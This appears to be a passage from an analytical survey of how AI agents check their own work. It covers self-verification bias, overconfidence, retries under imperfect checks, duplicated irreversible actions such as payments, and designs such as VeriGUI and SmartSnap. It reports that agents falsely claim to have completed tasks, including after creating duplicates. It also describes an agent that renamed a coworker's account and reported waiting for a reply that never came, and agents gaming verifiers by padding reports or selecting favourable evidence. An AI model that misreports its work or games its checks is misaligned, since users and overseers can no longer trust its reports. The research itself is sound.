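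A model can also do worst on its own errors simply because they are hard to find. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well models find errors in individual steps of solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in other models' solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's. Both caught a larger share of the errors made by Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model. Someone who tested only Gemini as a checker could easily have mistaken the difficulty of its errors for favouritism.

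Gemini may still have judged its own work somewhat leniently. It accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. GPT-5's acceptance rate for correct steps varied the least depending on whose solution it was checking.

A second model also has to be good at the task to help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), models that reviewed their own work had an F1 of 27.1%, while reviews by other models scored from 24.0% to 32.3%. Even the gap between the best and worst reviewers would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so the experiment gives little reason to think that independence alone improves a review.

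### Predicted and actual success

An agent can estimate its chance of success instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Its estimates are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the runs it rates at 70% succeed. They discriminate well if successful runs get higher estimates than failed ones, and AUROC measures this. An agent can do well on one of these and badly on the other.

Suppose two agents each do ten tasks and succeed on three.

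| Agent | Estimates for the 3 successes (%) | Estimates for the 7 failures (%) | Mean estimate (%) | Actual success rate (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95, 92, 88 | 90, 85, 84, 82, 80, 78, 76 | 85 | 30 | 0.95 |
| B | 30 for each | 30 for each | 30 | 30 | 0.50 |

Agent A's estimates are more useful than Agent B's, even though Agent A is very overconfident and Agent B is perfectly calibrated. A person who accepts only the runs that Agent A rates above 87% will get all three successes and one failure, while Agent B's estimates don't help anyone choose which runs to check. Agent A's problem is also easier to fix. With enough past results, a developer can work out how often runs rated 90% actually succeed and convert the estimates accordingly. AUROC doesn't change as long as the conversion keeps the estimates in the same order.

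Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared predicted and actual success on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One agent wrote a patch, and a new agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The new agent could read the files but couldn't run tests. It gave one estimate before the work began and another after reading the patch. In another version, it had to look for bugs before estimating. Some of the averages below come from adding the published gap to the actual success rate.

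| Model | Actual success (%) | Estimate before the work (%) | Estimate after reading the patch (%) | Estimate after looking for bugs (%) | AUROC: before / after / bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 70 | 73 | 61 | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 77 | 62 | 0.53 / 0.51 / 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 61 | 47 | 0.64 / 0.55 / 0.64 |

Every average estimate was far too high. Unlike those of agent A, these estimates also ranked the runs poorly, so correcting the overconfidence would not make them much more useful. Kaddour and colleagues showed this with GPT-5.2-Codex. They measured its calibration error, which sorts runs into groups with similar estimates and averages the gaps:

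Calibration error = Σ (runs in the group / all runs) × |mean estimate − actual success rate|

A simple mathematical adjustment reduced the error from 0.42 to 0.01. But an agent that always answered "35%" would also have an error close to zero.

Asking GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs lowered its estimates by about as much for good patches as for bad ones, so it got no better at telling them apart. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points for bad patches and 8 for good ones, which is more promising, but with only 27 successes the difference could be due to chance.

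All three models ranked runs slightly better before the work began than after reading the patch. These differences could also be chance, but one example shows how a patch might mislead. An agent gave a task a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on the exact name of a browser setting. A new agent that read a plausible patch estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

Estimates made during a run can become more accurate on average without helping anyone decide when to stop. As Claude's runs went on, its average estimated chance of success fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, while the actual success rate was 27%. But the estimates fell by similar amounts in successful and failed runs, and AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. An agent that used these estimates to decide when to ask for help would ask more often as the run continued, whether or not the run was going badly.

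Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave ten models 499 easier programming tasks. After every tool call, they asked the model, within the same conversation, to estimate how likely its own run was to succeed. All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Most could still rank tasks by likelihood of success better than chance, and four of the ten did so significantly better with their final estimates than with their first.

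Another of their experiments shows why overconfidence can be costly even when the ranking is useful. The researchers offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose tasks so that a model could do about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the contracts and made a profit, although it got no better at ranking them. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. The models generally made sensible choices given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high.

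Training may improve these estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that trains an agent's confidence at each step on whether the whole run succeeded. The researchers report that it can turn even a weak agent's confidence into a reliable early signal.

### Self-judgment or difficulty?

Khullar's models could tell their good patches from their bad ones almost perfectly in a new conversation, with an AUROC of 0.99. Kaddour's could barely do so, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58 after reading the patch. Both experiments had a model judge its own work outside the original conversation, so the bias that Khullar measured can't explain the gap. The two studies used different models and prompts, but the difficulty of the judgment probably explains much of the gap. Kaddour's tasks typically required changes to several files, and the agents could not run the code.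 By comparison, judging a patch inside the conversation that produced it lowered AUROC by only 0.07 to 0.10.

Kaddour and colleagues also had two models rate each other's patches, using a sample of 25. The table shows the average estimated chance of success.

| Rater | GPT-5.2-Codex's patches | Gemini 3 Pro's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

The researchers interpret GPT's higher rating of its own patches as self-preference, and note that Gemini rated its own lower. A simpler explanation is that both models judged GPT's patches to be better. On the full set of tasks, 35% of GPT's patches succeeded, compared with 22% of Gemini's. The two models' estimates averaged 73% for their own patches and 71% for each other's. Neither model was worse at ranking its own patches than the other model's.

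On hard coding tasks, then, models seem to misjudge their own work mostly because the work is hard to judge. A model can still be less accurate because the work is its own, especially when it checks in the same conversation where it did the work. Checking in a new conversation avoids that bias, but the medical-image experiment shows that the model can still be just as likely to repeat its original mistake.

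## What does an unreliable check do to a long task?

Even an unreliable check can make a long task more likely to succeed, because an agent that rejects a failed step can try it again. To model how much this helps, suppose the agent repeats each step until the check accepts it. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, a the chance that the check accepts a successful attempt, and b the chance that it accepts a failed one (the false acceptance rate).

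An attempt can earn acceptance in two ways. It can succeed and pass the check, with probability pa, or it can fail and pass anyway, with probability (1 − p)b. If every attempt has the same chances as the first, then:

P(check accepts an attempt) = pa + (1 − p)b

P(accepted step is truly complete) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Expected attempts per step = 1 / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose a task has 20 steps and all of them must be right. The table uses p = 0.90 and a = 0.85.

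| Check after each step | Accepted steps truly complete | 20-step runs fully correct | Average attempts per run | Run length at which half the runs are fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 12% | 20 | 7 steps |
| b = 0.30 | 96.2% | 46% | 25 | 18 steps |
| b = 0.015 | 99.8% | 96% | 26 | 354 steps |

These inputs are illustrative. A b of 0.30 means the check catches seven failures in ten. GPT-4 achieved a b of about 0.015 in the ECLAIR test, where a failed action left the screen unchanged. Few checks are likely to match that on ordinary failures.

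The effect of a check is easiest to see in odds, the chance that a step is complete divided by the chance that it isn't:

Odds after the check = odds before the check × a / b

Without a check, the odds that a step is correct are 9 to 1. The check with b = 0.30 multiplies those odds by about 2.8, to 25.5 to 1. In this model, any check helps if it accepts good steps at a higher rate than bad ones. The most accurate single model in CUARewardBench's step test accepted 89.0% of good steps and 55.5% of bad ones. At those rates, 26% of the 20-step runs would be fully correct, about twice as many as with no check.

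False acceptance limits the gain more than false rejection does. If the check with b = 0.30 never rejected good work, the share of fully correct runs would rise only from 46% to 52%. Halving b to 0.15 would raise it to 68%.

Real agents can't retry forever. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the same ceiling for systems that generate several answers and submit one that a verifier accepts, and adds a limit of N attempts. With s for the chance that the check accepts an attempt:

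P(step complete within N attempts) = (pa / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

With b = 0.30 and a single attempt, the agent completes and accepts a step only 76.5% of the time. This is worse than having no check, because the check discards good work and the agent has no second chance to produce it. The rate rises to 92.2% with two attempts and 95.4% with three. Iyengar found the same effect with a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. When the agent had one attempt per problem, filtering its work through a model-based verifier lowered its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

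### Repeating work that had already succeeded

In the example, 90% of first attempts succeed and the check rejects 15% of those, so the agent needlessly repeats 13.5% of its first attempts. The chance that this happens at least once in 20 steps is:

1 − (1 − 0.135)^20 = 94.5%

Lowering b does nothing about this, because the figure depends only on p and a.

Repeating a completed step is often harmless. Opening a page twice has the same result as opening it once, and programmers call such an action idempotent. But clicking a checkbox a second time clears it, a second payment charges the customer again, and the agent can't take back a second email. The retry model leaves out this damage because it treats a step as complete however many times the agent did it. If one of the 20 steps is a payment, the agent has a 13.5% chance of trying to pay again after the first payment has gone through.

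An agent can look for the payment before it retries, but it can't always determine from that whether the payment went through. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services for billing, email, software releases and similar work. Li introduced faults and counted duplicates using a ledger of everything the services had done. The table shows how often agents duplicated an action after each fault.

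| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The service acts, but its reply gets lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| The service acts, but returns an error | 8% | 47% |
| The request times out and takes effect later | 56% | about 70% |
| The network delivers the request twice | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models nearly always handled a lost reply correctly, because they looked for the result before trying again. When the request was still on its way, they found no result and sent a second request. When the network delivered a request twice, they saw an ordinary success message, so they had no reason to check.

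Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of delayed requests. Until it arrives, a request that is an hour away looks exactly the same to the agent as one that has vanished. An agent that always finishes the task when a request vanishes must send it again at some point. If it does so within the hour and the original was only delayed, it creates a duplicate.

Waiting before checking works if the delay is short and known. When every delayed request took effect after 90 seconds, agents that had to wait two minutes did the action exactly once in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even agents that had to wait an hour did so in only 84% of runs. A better solution is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. The service carries out each key's request only once, however many copies arrive. When Li added keys to every service that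 needed them, the duplicate rate across all the faults fell from 28% to 4%.

The agents seldom told the user about duplicates, and in 90% of the runs that had a duplicate, they reported the task as completed. They also showed no clear sign of taking more care with actions that can't be undone. They repeated an irreversible action without checking in 9.6% of cases and a reversible one in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

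Li's agents did better when a service gave them no way to look up the result of an action. Without a lookup, the frontier models usually asked a simulated human operator, and they duplicated 13% of actions after a fault, compared with about 30% when they could look up the result. A lookup that can't show a delayed request may therefore be worse than no lookup, because agents trust it.

These percentages describe what happens after a fault, and the study doesn't measure how often faults occur in ordinary use. The instructions told agents to do everything exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a lookup could resolve.

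### Do steps fail independently?

Multiplying the success rates of 20 steps assumes that each step fails independently of the others. *HEALTHADMINBENCH* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that can test this assumption. The benchmark has 135 hospital office tasks, such as requesting an insurer's approval for treatment, spread over a simulated patient-record system, two insurer websites and a fax service. The tasks contain 1,698 sub-tasks, an average of 12.6 each, and an agent must complete all of a task's sub-tasks to pass.

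The last column below raises each agent's sub-task success rate to the power of 12.6. All figures are percentages.

| Agent | Sub-tasks completed | Tasks completed | Tasks expected if sub-tasks failed independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, given a structured list of page elements | 89.7 | 51.9 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using screenshots and Anthropic's own tools | 78.4 | 36.3 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, using screenshots and OpenAI's own tools | 82.8 | 26.7 | 9 |

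The gap between sub-task and task success is large, but it would be even larger if sub-tasks failed independently. It is smaller partly because tasks vary in length and short ones are easier to finish without an error. But even if half the tasks had 5 sub-tasks and half had 20, with independent failures the first agent would complete 35% of tasks and the second 15%. Both did much better, so their failures must cluster in certain tasks.

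GPT-5.4 completed more sub-tasks but fewer whole tasks than Claude did from screenshots. In each task it failed, GPT-5.4 failed about three sub-tasks on average, while Claude failed about four, so GPT-5.4's failures were spread over more tasks. A sub-task success rate alone therefore can't show how often an agent will finish a whole task.

Some tasks may be harder than others, or one failure may cause the next. For example, an agent that never downloads a medical record can't attach it to the insurer's form. The published totals are consistent with either explanation, but Bedi and colleagues found examples of the second when they read Claude's runs. Agents avoided downloading and uploading files, forgot details they hadn't written down, and rarely went back for information they turned out to need.

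The task success rates may be somewhat too low. GPT-5.4 judged 521 of the sub-tasks, and it agreed with human reviewers 93.3% of the time on a sample of 60. One wrong rejection fails a whole task, so the judge's errors affect the task figures more than the sub-task figures.

### Failures that come back

When failures cluster in the same runs, more runs have none, which helps an agent that gets only one attempt. Clustering also makes retries less useful, because if a task fails because the agent misunderstands the software, the next attempt will probably fail too.

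In *KISS Sorcar* (2026), an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 attempted each of 89 command-line tasks five times and succeeded in 62.2% of attempts. If every attempt had that chance of success, the agent would fail about one task all five times and complete about eight all five times. It actually failed 19 every time and completed 39 every time. Retrying could help with the other 31, but the 19 probably needed a different approach or outside help.

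Iyengar found the same pattern in mathematics. A small Llama model succeeded in 27% of its attempts at 128 problems. If the problems had all been equally difficult, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them, but the model's measured success rate on each problem implied only 61%. The model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

The results in the 20-step example are much worse if the agent fails some steps every time it tries them. Suppose it can never complete 5% of steps and succeeds on 94.7% of attempts at the others, so p still averages 0.90. The share of fully correct runs falls from 46% to 24% with the weaker check and from 96% to 35% with the stronger one. Even a perfect check couldn't raise it above 36%.

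A strict check is still valuable here because it stops the agent from moving on from a step it hasn't completed. Suppose the agent may try an impossible step five times and the check judges each attempt independently. The weaker check accepts at least one of the five failures 83% of the time, and the stronger one 7% of the time. In the remaining cases, the agent runs out of attempts and can report that it is stuck.

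But a check's errors may not be independent across attempts. If the agent fails in exactly the same way each time, the check may give the same result each time, in which case four more attempts don't make the failure more likely to pass. In one set of mathematics problems that Iyengar examined, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges. So an average false acceptance rate can hide some failures that nearly always pass and others that rarely do. The danger is greater when the agent changes its work between attempts, because the more variations it tries, the more likely it is to produce a faulty one that passes.

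An agent that learns from the check's feedback may find such failures even faster. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) warns that a verifier that is reliable on separate cases can still let false acceptances build up when the system adapts to its verdicts. For example, an agent told that its report lacks evidence might add a convincing sentence instead of doing the missing work.

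Even without such adaptation, extra attempts can do more harm than good. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) tested models that kept writing programs until one passed a set of imperfect tests. The models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, and wrong programs were more likely to pass on the hard problems that remained. Once the researchers counted a penalty for each wrong program that passed, further attempts soon made the overall result worse.

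### Errors that carry over

The retry model also treats each step as independent of earlier ones, although a wrongly accepted step leaves an error that later steps may build on. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes failures in which an agent leaves a filter out of a database query and then bases all its later work on the result. That work can be consistent with the result and still be wrong, so a check that tests only whether each new step follows from the last could accept all of it.

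An earlier error can also make the model less accurate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) with a task that needed no planning. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number in a list and added that number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but by turn 15 even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main test, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

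To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns and varied how many wrong answers it contained. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the number of wrong answers rose. Much larger models stayed almost perfect when the record was correct but did worse when it contained errors. Asking models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem, but hiding the earlier turns reduced it.

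Versions of the Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most current agents use reasoning models, so they may be less vulnerable. They can still go wrong by relying on a false total or a missing file, because careful reasoning doesn't correct a wrong starting point.

Checks may also become less accurate as a run gets longer, as Sun and colleagues' judges did on OSWorld. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that in longer runs, models' ability to locate the first error declines more than their accuracy on individual steps. An agent that can't find the first error may fix a later symptom and leave the cause in place.

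*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced such errors through 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In the larger of its two collections, the error that caused the failure typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence against the error appeared in the record before the end, but an agent acted on it in only seven. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by changing the plan or trying again, but never fully removed the error. Often they changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

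These figures understate how often agents recover, because the study included only failed runs. A run in which the agent noticed and fixed an early error would probably have succeeded and been left out. Claude also did all the annotation. In 59% of runs in the larger collection, it placed the start of the error within one step of the mistake that people had marked as decisive. The researchers report no comparison with human annotators for its other judgments, such as whether the record contained evidence against the error.

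Going back to an earlier point is often not enough. Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would have started again with the same fault.

Restoring the agent's state also can't undo what it has done elsewhere. In a run described by Wang and colleagues, an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different coworker, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent would have cleared its belief that it had asked Alex but left the account with the wrong name.

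## Can agents be built to check their own work better?

Developers have tried to build better checks into agents, and they usually measure the result by how many more tasks the agents complete. This is a poor measure of how accurate the agents' verdicts are because, by the retry formula, even a weak check raises completion when the agent can try again. A fair test has to measure the accuracy of the verdicts separately from the benefit of extra attempts.

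### Sending finished work back

In *Multimodal Auto Validation For Self-Refinement in Web Agents*, Azam, Abuelsaad and colleagues (2024) added a validator to Agent-E, a web agent in which one model plans and another operates the browser. After each run, the validator judged whether the agent had completed the task. If it decided the agent hadn't, it explained what was missing, and the agent revised its plan and tried again.

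The tasks came from WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. The researchers tried three kinds of input for the validator and compared its verdicts with a person's labels. They then ran the full system on 322 of the tasks. Agent-E alone had succeeded on 76.2% of them. The first three columns of figures were calculated from the published counts of right and wrong verdicts. All figures are percentages.

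| What the validator read | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Runs rejected | Tasks completed with retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's text log | 89 | 70 | 26 | 79.8 |
| Screenshots | 67 | 83 | 44 | 81.2 |
| Screenshots and the agent's final answer | 84 | 80 | 32 | 79.4 |

The validator that read only screenshots agreed with the person on 70.0% of runs, less often than one that accepted every run would have. Yet the agent completed the most tasks with it. This validator caught the most failures, but it also rejected the most runs, so the agent would have had the most second attempts. Azam and colleagues didn't test an agent that tried again whatever the verdict, so the experiment can't separate the effect of catching failures from that of extra attempts. The differences are also small, with the best result about 16 tasks above the baseline. The results with screenshots leave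 out tasks for which the software captured none.

Most of the failures the validator caught probably stayed failures. With the text log, it caught failures in 17.7% of all runs, but retries raised the success rate by only 3.6 points. Unless retries also spoiled many good runs, only about a fifth of the caught failures became successes. (This is a rough figure, because the researchers used a newer model, GPT-4o, as the validator in the retry experiment.)

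The best input for the validator depended on the website. On Booking.com, the agent often failed to set a filter but assumed that it had, so the log contained the same error. The validator correctly judged 70% of those runs from the log and 85% from screenshots. On Wolfram Alpha, where the answer is a piece of text, it correctly judged 91% from the log and 33% from screenshots.

### Predicting what an action should do

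A validator that waits until the end can't stop an agent from building on an early mistake. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Act Blindly*, put a check into every step of VeriGUI, a phone agent. At each step, the agent:

1. compares the screen with the effect it predicted for its last action, and gives a verdict of "success" or "no change";
2. plans the next action if the last one worked, or works out what went wrong and plans a correction if it didn't;
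3. outputs the action;
4. predicts what the screen will show afterwards, which becomes the test for the next verdict.

In one training example, a user wants to hear a particular sleep track. The agent has waited five seconds, predicting that the track would appear and start playing, but the app still shows its search page. The right response is to give the verdict "no change" and then type the track's title into the search box.

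Recordings of people using phones contain few failures, so Zhang and colleagues made their own. They had GPT-4o generate a plausible wrong action, such as a tap slightly off target. They then put it in the history as the agent's last action and paired it with the screen from before that action, so that it appeared to have had no effect. These synthetic failures made up 30% of the training examples. The researchers first trained the model to imitate the correct responses to both kinds of example, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

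The reward had three parts:

Reward = action + 0.5 × effect + 0.5 × verdict

The action part was +1 for the right action and −1 for a wrong one. The effect part measured how closely the agent's prediction matched one written by GPT-4o, which discourages vague predictions like "the screen will change" that almost any result would satisfy. The verdict part was +1 for a correct verdict, −0.5 for calling a successful action a failure, and −2 for calling a failed action a success.

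These penalties determine how sure the agent should be before it claims success. If q is the chance that the last action worked, the expected verdict rewards are:

"Success": q − 2(1 − q) = 3q − 2

"No change": (1 − q) − 0.5q = 1 − 1.5q

Claiming success gives a higher expected reward only when q is above two thirds. With equal penalties, the threshold would be one half. But 70% of the training examples were successes, so a model that couldn't tell successes from failures would still score slightly higher by always claiming success.

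Zhang and colleagues tested recovery with a benchmark they built in the same way as the synthetic failures. They counted how often a model repeated the failed action and how often it chose the correct one. They also simulated whole tasks by returning the same screen after every wrong action and allowing twice as many steps as the task needed. The table shows results, in percent, for the smaller version of VeriGUI over the course of its training.

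| Training so far | Single steps correct | Repeated the failed action | Chose the correct action after a failure | Tasks completed without an error | All tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) | 31.2 | 30.0 | 35.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Successful examples only | 42.6 | 30.4 | 29.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Successful examples and synthetic failures | 41.7 | 26.5 | 45.5 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 46.6 | 24.3 | 51.1 | 13.3 | 16.7 |

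The second and third rows are the strongest evidence for training on failures. With this training, the model got no better at ordinary steps but recovered from failures far more often. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the action left recovery at 44.9%. Adding the verdict reward raised it to 48.1%, and then adding the effect reward raised it to 51.1%. Performance on ordinary steps rose too, so part of the improvement in recovery probably came from choosing better actions in general.

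Most of the gain in completed tasks came from better actions, and little came from recovering after errors. The share of tasks that the agent completed despite an error, which is the difference between the last two columns, stayed at about 3.3% after each stage of training. In the larger version, with 7 billion parameters, total completions rose from 10.6% to 23.5%, and error-free runs made up 10.5 of those 12.9 points. All the models had the same step limit, so more attempts can't explain the gain.

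The published tables don't include scores for the verdicts themselves. Not repeating a failed action suggests that a model has noticed the failure. The larger VeriGUI repeated the failed action in 15.6% of cases, more than UI-TARS-7B, another phone agent (13.4%), or GPT-5.1 (11.0%). But it chose the correct next action in 52.5% of cases, compared with 45.5% for UI-TARS-7B and 21.9% for GPT-5.1. An action counted as correct only if it matched the recording, so models got no credit for recovering by another route.

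The design's main weakness is its assumption that a failed action leaves the screen unchanged. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which repeated ineffective actions caused 72.3% of failures, so the assumption covers a common problem. But a fifth of their synthetic errors target the wrong item on the screen, and in real use such a tap would often open that item. VeriGUI's training included no examples of this result, and its only verdict for a screen that changed in the wrong way is "no change". The ECLAIR test had the same gap, since every failed action came with two identical screens.

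In live tests on AndroidWorld, the larger VeriGUI scored 25.1%, compared with 14.9% for its base model. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that it learned a general habit of checking. But it had also trained on a large collection of recorded phone tasks, and the live tests didn't include a version trained only on successful examples.

The check made each step of the larger model take 86% longer, but whole runs took only 29% longer. Since the agent wasted fewer steps, it produced slightly less text per run than its base model.

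### A check before the agent can finish

*Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes VLAA-GUI, which changes the software around a model without training the model further. It is designed to stop agents from finishing too early and from repeating actions that don't work. It can also look up instructions for unfamiliar software.

At the start of a task, the agent turns the instruction into one to three conditions it can check on the screen. If a condition involves an exact value, such as a colour code, the agent must find that value written on the screen or in a program's output. It reviews the conditions at every step and may declare the task done only when all of them hold.

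A judge, which is the same model in a separate call, then has to agree. It receives the original instruction, the current screenshot and the recent history. It rereads the instruction in case the agent's conditions missed something. It is instructed to reject when in doubt and to look for visible confirmation that a file was saved or a message sent. If it accepts but also lists missing steps or uses a phrase such as "not sure", the software changes the verdict to a rejection. After any rejection, the agent receives the reasons and continues.

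In one run, the agent had to make a presentation's slide numbers red. It changed one master slide, the template that controls the other slides, and declared the task done. The judge rejected this because the number was still grey and the agent hadn't saved the file. The agent looked up instructions, found a second master slide and changed that too. The judge rejected the work again because the file was unsaved, then accepted it after the agent saved the file.

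The second mechanism, a loop breaker, has three rules. If an action produces no visible change twice, the agent must switch method, for example from clicking to a keyboard shortcut. If the same screen appears three times without progress, the agent must change its whole strategy. After every action, another call to the model reviews the recent history and can trigger a change.

Han and colleagues removed each mechanism in turn to measure its effect. They tested on 361 OSWorld tasks and the 154 tasks in WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows. The last two columns show how many percentage points each mechanism added to the success rate.

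| Agent's model and benchmark | Step limit | Success with everything (%) | Completion check | Loop breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld | 15 | 64.1 | +2.5 | +1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld | 50 | 71.1 | +2.6 | +1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld | 100 | 71.7 | +2.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, OSWorld | 15 | 43.2 | −11.3 | −6.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, OSWorld | 50 | 63.1 | −2.9 | +4.2 |
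| Gemini 3 Flash, OSWorld | 100 | 68.8 | +1.4 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, WindowsAgentArena | 50 | 60.4 | +9.1 | +7.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, WindowsAgentArena | 100 | 61.0 | +9.7 | +5.2 |

Most of the OSWorld gains are 5 to 15 tasks, so some could be due to chance. The two largest effects are more convincing. With only 15 steps, Gemini completed about 40 fewer tasks with the completion check, because collecting proof used up steps it needed for the work. On Windows, the check helped a lot, mostly in office programs, where success rose from 11.6% to 32.6% under the 50-step limit.

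The number of true completion claims in the table below was calculated from the published number of false ones and the share of claims that were correct.

| Agent's model, OSWorld | Step limit | False claims: without / with check | True claims: without / with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 105 / 91 | about 240 / 252 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 102 / 100 | about 236 / 237 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 97 / 72 | about 233 / 212 |
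| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 63 / 28 | about 194 / 150 |

Under the tightest limit, the check removed 35 false claims but also 44 true ones. This would look like the check's best result if we counted only false claims. With Sonnet and 100 steps, false claims fell and true claims rose, as they should with a good check.

Even then, more than a quarter of Sonnet's completion claims were false, and 92% of its failures ended in a false claim. Some of these apparent false claims may be scoring errors of the kind Dong and colleagues found. Han and colleagues point out that a screen can look right while the file behind it is wrong or not yet saved. The judge may also share the agent's misreadings, because it is the same model.

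### More work or better judgment?

A smaller experiment on 60 OSWorld tasks shows how much extra work each mechanism caused. All the agents used Gemini 3 Flash and could take up to 100 steps. The costs are minimums, because Han and colleagues couldn't track every charge.

| Version | Success (%) | Actions per task | Model calls per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 65.1 | 16.8 | 28 | at least $0.14 |
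| With completion check | 67.2 | 27.3 | at least 89 | at least $0.72 |
| With loop breaker | 69.0 | 14.3 | at least 42 | at least $0.32 |
| With both, and search | 77.2 | 19.7 | 47 | at least $0.32 |

With the completion check alone, the agent took 63% more actions and its tracked cost was five times as high, but its success rate rose by only 2.1 points, or little more than one task. A gain that small, with so much extra work, is no evidence that the check's verdicts were good. A useful control would be to reject the agent's first completion claim every time, without looking at the work, and tell it to keep going.

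With the loop breaker, however, the agent completed more tasks with fewer actions, so the gain can't have come simply from working longer. The loop breaker's first two rules are easy to apply reliably because they depend on whether an action or a screen has repeated and don't require a judgment about success. In the main OSWorld test with 100 steps, the share of Gemini's steps wasted in loops fell from 4.9% to 2.8%.

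The combination did better than any single mechanism and took fewer actions than the completion check alone. The slide-number run suggests this is because a rejection is more useful to an agent that can find out what to do next. But the 60 tasks weren't a random sample, and Han and colleagues don't claim that the results are statistically significant.

### Letting the agent choose the evidence

A judge reading the record of a long run may miss the one screen that shows whether the task was done. Because the agent did the work, it could point the judge to that screen. Cai, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained phone agents to do this in *SmartSnap*.

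When the agent judges that it has finished, it reviews its run and submits one to three pieces of evidence, each an action together with the screen that followed it. The agent picks them by number and the software copies them from the record, so the agent can't reword or invent what happened. The verifier reads only the task, the agent's final message and this evidence.

The agent can also take extra actions to get better evidence. After installing a browser extension, for example, it can check the toolbar for the new icon, since the installation window closing is weak evidence that the installation worked. A judge that evaluates the work later can't always run such checks, because the system may no longer exist.

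The verifier in training was DeepSeek-R1, which read each submission three times. The agent received 0.2 points for relevant evidence and another 0.8 if the verifier accepted the task as complete at least twice. It lost 1 point for a submission in the wrong format. Cai and colleagues tested the agents on the 138 tasks of AndroidLab, a phone benchmark. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Model | No extra training | Ordinary demonstrations | Demonstrations with evidence | The same, then reinforcement learning |
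|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 20.3 | 23.9 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.3 | 20.3 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.1 | 19.6 | 26.8 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.1 | 22.5 | 29.0 | 34.8 |

All four models did better after learning from demonstrations with evidence. Cai and colleagues suggest that looking for proof teaches an agent to break a task into parts. However, better examples could explain some or all of the gain, because DeepSeek-V3.1 and a large Qwen model produced the demonstrations with evidence, while the ordinary ones came from an existing dataset.

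The agents took fewer turns as reinforcement learning went on, so the later gains didn't come from more attempts within a run. But the experiment doesn't show that the selected evidence led to better verdicts, because any reasonably accurate reward can improve an agent and no agent learned from a judge that read whole runs. Cai and colleagues also don't compare the verifier's verdicts with human labels. A different model, GLM4, scored the final tests after reading the whole run, so those results also depend on a judge.

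Reading three screens should cost less than reading thirty. The saving depends on trusting the agent's selection, and the agent can leave out whatever would count against it. Cai and colleagues reject written summaries as evidence because an agent has an incentive to omit its failures, but the same incentive applies when it selects screens. Suppose that an agent has failed and that selective evidence has a chance b of fooling the verifier:

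Reward for showing the failure = 0.2

Reward for showing only what looks good = 0.2 + 0.8b

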